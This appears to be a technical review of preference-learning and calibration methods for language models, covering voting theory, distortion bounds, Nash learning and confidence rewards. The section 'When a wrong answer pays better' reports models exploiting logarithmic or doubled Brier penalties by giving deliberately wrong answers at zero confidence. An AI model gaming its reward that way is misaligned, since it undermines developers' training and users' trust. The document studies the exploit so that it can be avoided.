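Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, but red has the most points because everyone prefers it to green. Solving the equation above for these votes gives red a score about 0.31 higher than blue's, which implies that 58% of voters prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. If a policy starts with equal probability on red and blue, training with β at 0.1 gives red about 95% of their combined probability.

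Without green, blue wins 60% of its comparisons with red and scores higher. Adding green, which no voter prefers to red, therefore reverses the result. Adding a second option that every voter ranks next to green widens red's lead to 12 points against blue's 9.

For colours, red may be a fair choice, since nobody ranks it last. It is harder to defend if blue is a correct answer, red is a well-written error and green is a clumsy version of the same error. Three raters know the correct answer. The other two believe the error, so they prefer even the clumsy version to the correct answer. Most raters know that the well-written error is wrong, but it still gets the highest score because the data include the clumsy version.

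Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the colour example with Gemma 2 2B, a small base model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five voters' preferences, trained a reward model on them and then trained a policy with PPO. The policy answered red almost every time. When they repeated the experiment with only red and blue, the policy almost never answered red. They acknowledge that a strong KL penalty would keep the policy closer to its starting point, but this doesn't make its answers match the voters' preferences any better.

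Borda voting also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three voters who favour blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would fall to 4 points and green would rise to 5, so blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could influence a trained model this way.

### A small gain and a large loss

Suppose raters compare a confident answer that contains an error with a hedged version. Of these raters, 70% miss the error and value the confident answer 1 point more than the hedged one. The other 30% see the error and value the confident answer 10 points less. The confident answer wins 70% of the comparisons, so its score is about 0.85 higher. But the average difference in value is

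$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3$$

With β at 0.1, a policy that began evenly split would give the confident answer 99.98% of the time.

If the 30% lost only a tenth of a point, the average would be +0.67 and the confident answer would be the better choice. The comparisons would look the same, because each rater reports which answer she prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any deterministic method that learns from such comparisons alone, there is some group of raters for which it ranks answers differently from their average values, even with unlimited data.

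The average is not always the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The values also reflect only how the raters see the answers. People who miss the error may act on it and suffer the same loss as everyone else, in which case even −2.3 is too favourable.

Real raters are less consistent than this, and how consistently they choose an answer partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. If each rater's picks followed the Bradley-Terry formula, those who gain 1 point would pick the confident answer 73% of the time and those who lose 10 would almost never pick it, so it would win only 51% of comparisons overall. But a rater who loses 5 points would also pick it less than 1% of the time, so the data would look nearly the same for a large loss and a very large one.

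### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling preferences can reduce average benefit. They assume that each rater gives every answer a value u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The sharpness s (β in the paper) measures how reliably she picks the answer she values more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average value to that of the policy the method produces, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

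They first leave out the KL penalty. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$d(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

Borda's distortion is at most the square of this.

| Sharpness s | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
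| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Borda's true worst case may be lower than the values in the last column, but for large s it is at least about s, which is twice the best possible guarantee.

The limit comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep near zero and flat further out. Suppose s is 5, and 20% of raters value one answer at 1 while the other 80% value it at 0. The first group values each alternative at 0, and the second values it at 0.1. The first answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the comparison data don't favor it. Yet its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove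 the lower limit.

The KL penalty can make RLHF much worse. In the proof, the policy can't reach the best answer within its limit on divergence and has to choose between two others, and the reward model may rank those two wrongly. For example, let s again be 5 and suppose there are three answers with these values:

| | Value to 97% of raters | Value to 3% of raters | Average value | Win rate against C |
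|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

If C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, and B scores higher. This does no harm without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since the policy moves to C. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the policy has to stay close to it, the policy will favor B, whose average value is less than a sixth of A's. With s at 10, a similar example can give a ratio of 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion may have no limit.

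These results are worst cases for populations that the researchers constructed, not measurements of trained language models. The exponential result also depends on raters mostly comparing answers that the starting model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

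### Losses without disagreement

Pooling can cause losses even when every rater agrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats the questions as voters and the model's ways of answering them as candidates. A model can't have a separate strategy for each possible question, so training has to choose strategies that work across many questions. The comparisons record which strategy did better on each question, but not by how much.

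The next table follows one of their examples, with numbers and strategies added for illustration. The model can't tell three questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Recheck, then answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Use a specialised method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

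Rechecking has the highest total but never comes first on any question, so answering at once wins under the Borda count. Similarly, an appropriate hedge is slightly worse than a plain statement whenever the claim is right, and its benefit when the claim is wrong counts as only one more win.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond Borda. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there are values for which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are many more possible questions than strategies.

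One test of the effect in practice used pairs of correct answers to 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. Only one answer in each pair included a recheck of earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This preference is understandable, since both answers were correct and the recheck only made one of them longer. The test leaves open whether human raters would prefer the direct answer as strongly.

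In theory, asking raters for a few numerical scores could remove most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed limit for any number of strategies if it can also ask for some scores. The number of scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could also flag especially bad answers. In the 70–30 example, asking a few of the 30% how serious the error was would reveal the large loss. But in the early experiments on language models, people gave comparisons more consistently than absolute numbers, and a rater who wants to influence the result could exaggerate.

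### Unanimous preferences, majorities and cycles

Voting theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, simple requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two of them to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to agree with the majority on every pair of answers, if some ranking can do so.

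Ge and colleagues studied linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they proved that training with any of a broad class of convex losses can violate two axioms. The first is that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. The second is that training should reproduce the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. In their counterexample, training violates both. They also show that majorities can lose even when raters compare every pair equally often.

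The two failures have different causes. If each rater has a consistent ranking and everyone puts one answer above another, the first answer also has a higher Borda count, so a reward model that could give each answer any score would score it higher too. A linear reward model can fail to do so because it scores all answers with the same weights, and adjusting them to fit some pairs better can worsen the fit on others. The majority failure doesn't depend on linearity, as the colours example shows. A real reward model has a linear output layer but also learns its own features, so the theorem doesn't establish how often such models overrule a unanimous preference.

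Other rules satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues propose one based on Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. With the five voters, blue beats two options, red beats one and green beats none. Hollender and Kraiczy show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can also satisfy both axioms, according to a summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing the axioms.

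No score can follow the majority if preferences form a cycle. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. To match these proportions, the score would have to fall by log 2, or about 0.69, from the first answer to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first.

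A reward model might avoid such a conflict by failing to distinguish the answers. Dong and colleagues split the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{lost detail}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{conflict}}$$

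Here p̄ is the true share of raters who prefer one answer in a pair, p̃ is the average of that share over all pairs the reward model represents identically, and p̂ is the share its scores predict. Giving the model a richer representation of the answers reduces the gap between p̄ and p̃, but it can widen the gap between p̃ and p̂ by exposing more preference cycles, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

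The researchers tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot replies, and the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. This result needs some caution because a model with a richer representation can always ignore the extra detail, so its best achievable loss can't be higher. Any rise in the total must come from how the scores were fitted or from the limits placed on them. In the example of the cycle, the lowest excess loss is about 0.057 per pair whether the model uses the first of the researchers' two features or both. That loss comes entirely from lost detail with one feature and entirely from conflict with two.

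### When pooled training follows the majority

With only two answers, Borda count and majority vote always agree. They also agree when a single set of scores can reproduce every pair's win rate, for example when all raters have the same values and their random mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The answer that wins more than half of the comparisons in a pair then also gets the higher fitted score.

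Majority preferences can be free of cycles and still not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a cycle, some answer beats every other by majority. In the colour example that answer is blue, and the ranking blue, red, green agrees with all three majorities. But everyone prefers red to green and most prefer blue to red, so the formula requires nearly everyone to prefer blue to green, and only 60% do.

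Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice solves this problem. The three labels are then blue over red, blue over green and red over green. The ranking blue, red, green satisfies all three, and training on equal numbers of each pair recovers it. Majority labels omit how close each vote was, but in this case they give a more faithful ranking than the votes do.

According to a 2025 analysis by Xiao, Shi and others, which Dong and colleagues mention, RLHF also follows the majority if a single rater labels each comparison. This may be because one label per pair works like a majority label, since a ranking can satisfy every label as long as the labels contain no cycle. But each label then reflects only one person's preference, which may differ from the majority's. If one of the five voters is chosen at random to compare red and blue, there is a 40% chance that she picks red.

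### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which needs only ordinary comparisons and no record of who made them. Like Zhang and colleagues' later model, it predicts a spread of scores for each answer. When that spread is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, training minimises

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

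for each pair in which a beat b. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version predicts probabilities for a fixed list of possible scores.

They tested both on hh-rlhf, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. With the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the model detected the mixture of standards without labels showing which one applied to each pair.

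The predicted range can also make training more cautious. A developer can rank answers by a very low point in the distribution, such as the 1st percentile, so that answers with mixed reactions rank lower. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
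|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, both: mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, both: lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, both: mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, both: lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when its lower end was used. The experiment tested reward models but didn't train a policy on them. The method makes a policy avoid any answer that divides people, including a true one that many raters reject. The developer has to decide how cautious the policy should be.

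### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF and related methods try to stop a majority from overruling everyone else. They require either a record of which group each rater belongs to or enough comparisons per rater to infer groups. Each group g gets its own reward r_g, and a max-min objective raises the average reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

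*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an extreme case of a more flexible rule, which maximises the average benefit while limiting how much any person or group can lose. Suppose a confident answer is worth 1 point more than a hedged one to 70% of users and 2 points less to the other 30%. The confident answer is better by 0.1 points on average, so a policy that maximises the average always gives it, while a max-min policy never does. If no group may lose more than 1 point on average, the more flexible rule gives the confident answer half the time.

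Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if each person's values are linear in a fixed set of features, a single list of numbers captures how a model affects everyone. Finding the best policy under given limits is then a linear optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. They illustrate different rules with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems. These examples show how the rules divide gains and losses, but they don't test whether the model's answers are true.

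The main drawback of a rule that favors the worst-off group is that the groups' rewards have to be comparable. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every score for one group can change which group appears worst off. The rule also gives a small group great influence even if its objection is mistaken.

### Playing answers against each other

Nash learning does without a score for each answer. It uses the comparisons to estimate P(y ≻ y′), the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

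$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks that answer. If preferences form a cycle, it chooses randomly among the answers in the cycle.

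In their experiment with Gemma 2 2B, they trained a second policy with self-play preference optimisation, a method of this type. This policy answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the voters' preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time, while the policy trained with PPO settled on one colour. These tests used three one-word answers and invented voters, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works on ordinary prompts.

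Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds d(s), the best possible guarantee, even when divergence from the starting model is limited. At a sharpness of 5, this bound is 2.53. The proof works because the policy must at least tie with every other policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average value.

Nash learning is more complicated to train than RLHF, since the policy needs an opponent and the preference model has to judge pairs. It also does nothing to preserve uncertainty. Without a penalty, it always gives an answer that 51% of raters prefer, just as RLHF does when there are two answers.

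### Separate scores for qualities and for people

Another way to keep information is to have raters judge several qualities separately. A developer trains one reward for each quality and optimises a combination, such as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

On hh-rlhf, separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness each did better on their own standard than a single model trained on both kinds of data. The helpfulness model was 4.4 points more accurate about helpfulness than the combined model. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the combined model. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that training separate models requires knowing which standard each rater applied, which is impossible if raters interpret the same instructions differently without saying so.

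Scoring each quality separately requires more labels, and someone has to choose the weights w_k. A separate accuracy score is also only as reliable as the judgements behind it. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers checking specifically for factual errors reported fewer in assertive answers, so a preference for confidence can affect an accuracy score too.

Personalised rewards separate preferences by person rather than by quality. The reward model receives information about the user, such as her earlier choices, and the policy maximises the reward predicted for her. In the college admissions example, low-income students could then read about the Pell Grant without other students having to read about it too. The developer needs data on each user but has little on new ones. Personalisation can also do harm when users differ in what they know rather than what they need, because a reward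 fitted to a user's choices will reflect her misconceptions.

### Errors that no rater can see

The table applies the alternatives to the earlier example, in which 70% of raters gain 1 point from a confident error and 30% lose 10. In the last column, no rater notices the error, so all of them gain 1. Both columns assume no KL penalty.

| Method | 30% of raters see the error | No rater sees the error |
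|---|---|---|
| Single pooled score | Confident | Confident |
| Distribution of scores, lowest 1% | Hedged, if other comparisons show that the confident answer divides people more | Confident |
| Max-min | Hedged | Confident |
| Nash learning | Confident | Confident |
| Separate accuracy score | Depends on its weight and on who judges accuracy | Confident |
| Personalised reward | Confident for the 70%, hedged for the 30% | Confident |

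Some of the methods help when a minority notices the error. The personalised reward helps in the least useful way, because it gives the error to the users who can't recognise it. The cautious method and max-min protect the minority whether or not it is right. If 30% of raters strongly objected to a true answer because of a common misconception, both methods would hedge or drop that answer too. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, at most a quarter of disagreements involved errors, so most minority objections don't indicate that an answer is false.

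None of the methods helps when nobody sees the error. Suppose raters compare two dates for an obscure treaty, 1743 and 1747, and none of them knows which is right. They choose 1743 in 70% of comparisons because that answer sounds more certain. They would have made the same choices if the true date had been 1747. Whatever method a developer uses, the same data lead to the same policy:

$$P(\text{data}\mid 1743) = P(\text{data}\mid 1747) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(\pi\mid 1743) = P(\pi\mid 1747)$$

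If the resulting policy answers 1743 with probability t, its chance of being right is t when 1743 is the true date and at most 1 − t when the other date is. Therefore, no method can guarantee a chance above one half. Gölz and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that comparisons can hide the strength of people's preferences. They don't apply it to factual errors, but it carries over directly. Recording the raters' identities, confidence or separate judgements of accuracy doesn't help if those don't depend on the true date either.

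The argument covers only what the raters contribute. The reward model starts as a language model, which may have been pretrained on text about the treaty. If raters can check other dates and usually choose the true ones, the reward model might come to favour answers that match what it learned in pretraining, and so score the right date higher. This could happen under any of the above methods of combining votes, because it depends on what the model has learned and how well it generalises.

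The starting policy may also contain information about the date. If raters favour the firmer answer by the same margin whichever date is true, RLHF makes the policy too confident. Even then, the trained policy gives 1743 a higher probability when the starting policy's information supported that date than when it didn't.

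## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

A language model can have information about which of its answers are wrong even when no rater does. Ordinary preference training doesn't reward the model for using this information when it states its confidence, and a reward model that gives higher scores to high confidence penalises it for doing so. Researchers have tried two kinds of change to the reward. One corrects the bias towards high confidence without using any correct answers. The other checks each answer against a known correct answer and scores the stated confidence by how well it predicted whether the model was right.

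### Repairs that need no correct answers

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs for the bias they had found in reward models. PPO-M changes the reward model itself. It takes pairs from existing preference data in which the chosen answer clearly outscored the rejected one, and attaches a random high confidence score h and a random low one l to each answer. An existing reward model R then trains further on the loss

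$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The loss is low when high confidence raises the score of chosen answers and lowers the score of rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO. It removes the confidence score from a reply, has the reward model score the rest, and computes

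$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a reply that scores 1.5 earns 2 with full confidence and 1 with none. A reply that scores 0.5 earns 0 with full confidence and 1 with none.

The table shows Llama3-8B's direct answers on CommonsenseQA. The last column again estimates average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy.

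| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 82% |

PPO-C cut ECE by almost three quarters compared with ordinary PPO but hardly changed AUROC. The model stated lower confidence overall without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Results on the other question sets were similar. With direct answers, both fixes lowered ECE on all six sets, while AUROC rose in seven of the 12 comparisons with ordinary PPO and fell in five.

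The repairs look better against the run that asked for confidence scores but kept the biased reward model, with a higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons. So they are useful mostly for preventing the damage that a biased reward does when training includes confidence scores, and they add little to what the model could do before.

Their design may explain why. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence is always 0 or 10, depending on whether the expected reward score is above average. PPO-C also compares reward scores across prompts, although the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set a common zero for them. PPO-M compares high confidence only with low confidence, so it doesn't teach the reward model when a 7 is more appropriate than a 10. Under both methods, a persuasive falsehood that the reward model scores highly will still get a higher reward when stated with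 high confidence.

Leng and colleagues also add PPO-M's two comparisons to the DPO loss, and report lower ECE with no loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding correctness alone

For questions with known answers, a developer can replace the reward model with a check that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the incentive to write persuasive errors, but it doesn't reward accurate confidence. An answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 on average whether the model states 5% confidence or 100%.

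In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model this way with GRPO. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When they asked the model for its confidence after training, ECE was 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures.

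The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.72, though its ECE was 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so the tokens have probabilities close to 1 when it writes that answer down.

Training on correctness can also make probabilities less informative. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 problems. They measured a version of AUROC based on how often a right response had lower perplexity than a wrong response to the same problem. It fell steadily as GRPO raised accuracy.

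Their explanation is that GRPO's updates increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(o_1)-\ell(o_2))(R_1-R_2)\big]$$

where o₁ and o₂ are two responses to a problem, ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token, and R is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. When one is right and the other wrong, the product is the margin by which the right response is more probable. GRPO's objective depends on the total of these margins, while AUROC counts how many are positive. Margins of 1, 1 and −0.5 total 1.5, with two of the three pairs in the right order. Margins of 5, −0.5 and −0.5 total 4, but only one pair is in the right order.

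The argument shows only that AUROC can fall as the reward rises. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on seven other tasks, AUROC was almost the same before and after GRPO.

Wang and colleagues replace each margin t with −log(1 + exp(−t/τ)), where τ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training then acts mostly on pairs in the wrong order and little on pairs that are already far apart. To reduce noise, they also ignore right responses that are very improbable under the starting model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that are very probable under it, which may contain one small slip. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the larger model's AUROC was 0.79, versus 0.54 under GRPO, and its accuracy was at least as high.

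This helps a developer choose among several responses to one problem. A user more often has one answer to each of many questions and wants to know which answers to check, and the within-problem AUROC doesn't measure that. A user also can't read perplexity as a percentage.

### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward:

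$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a model has a 40% chance of being right, its average reward is −0.2 when it states 100% confidence and 0.16 when it states 40%. Stating its true chance of being right, p, is always best because that makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then p², so the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

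Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on the same HotpotQA questions, then tested it on those questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. They compared its stated confidence with several confidence estimates for the model trained on correctness alone. One estimate came from a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict which of the correctness-only model's answers are right.

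| Confidence signal | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

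RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62%, one percentage point below that of the model trained on correctness alone. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, RLCR improved both measures. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the stated confidence helps to find errors, though answer probabilities still did slightly better on the training task. When trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward.

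According to *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an MIT EECS news article about the work, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model. The table supports this for the other question sets, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, however, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose while the model stayed almost certain of every answer.

The article also reports that, besides warning users, the confidence figures can help choose among the model's several answers to the same question. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gives better results as the number of answers grows.

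### When a wrong answer pays better

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and is closer to the cross-entropy used in pretraining. For a stated confidence q, it adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still best for any given answer. But the model also chooses which answer to give, and it can always earn 0 by giving one that is surely wrong and stating zero confidence.

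The table shows the expected reward for an honest model. The middle column is RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with even odds of being right scores about −0.19, so a deliberate error scores higher. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem for answers with less than a 50% chance.

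A calibration penalty can favor a worse answer if the expected penalty grows faster than the expected correctness reward as p, the chance of being right, rises from zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right is slightly harder to predict than an answer that is certain to be wrong, so its expected penalty is larger. If the Brier penalty has weight k, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which has a slope of 1 − k at p = 0. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight that never gives a worse answer a higher expected reward. The slope of the expected logarithmic penalty grows without bound as p approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward can offset it everywhere. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if the correctness reward is large enough.

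In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models actually exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which often removed evidence needed to answer the question. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
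|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the Brier or logarithmic score was the whole reward, accuracy fell to almost zero.

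The exploit doesn't appear in every run. The doubled Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, but on the harder DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so a developer who tested on only one set could miss the problem. Tan and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty at about a fifth of the weight and found no sign of the exploit. With that penalty, the exploit is still possible in theory, but only for answers with less than a 1 in 203 chance of being right, and limiting the range of confidence values would rule it out for those too.

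### Rewards that tolerate overconfidence or underconfidence

Many different rewards make honest confidence optimal. Tan and colleagues write f(c) for the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. Honesty is optimal if, at every level of confidence,

$$\frac{f'(c)}{-g'(c)} = \frac{1-c}{c}$$

with f rising and g falling. At 80% confidence, for example, a small increase must cost four times as much when the answer is wrong as it gains when the answer is right. If a right answer also earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, a deliberate error never pays.

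The condition fixes the ratio between the gain and the loss, but their sizes can vary with c. Rewards that satisfy it can therefore penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating its confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Reward | Stating 90% | Stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
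| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

An ideal learner would state 70% under the last three rewards. Real training is imprecise, so its mistakes should tend to fall on the side the reward penalizes less. Experiments with three small models mostly confirmed this. The correctness reward produced the most overconfidence, and models became less overconfident as the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many replies had an invalid format.

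Tan and colleagues say that accuracy under these rewards was largely similar to that under the correctness reward. This is true for most of them, but with the Brier-log hybrid, accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems was 33% instead of 53%. The hybrid's penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, which might make training less stable. In medicine, a developer might still accept some loss of accuracy for a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

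### Grading that pays for "I don't know"

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence is useless to the user, but "Unknown" can be a good answer. Ordinary benchmarks give no points for either "Unknown" or a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Kalai and colleagues proposed a different way of grading in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they developed into a 2026 article in *Nature*. As Tan and colleagues describe it, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. The expected score for answering is

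$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

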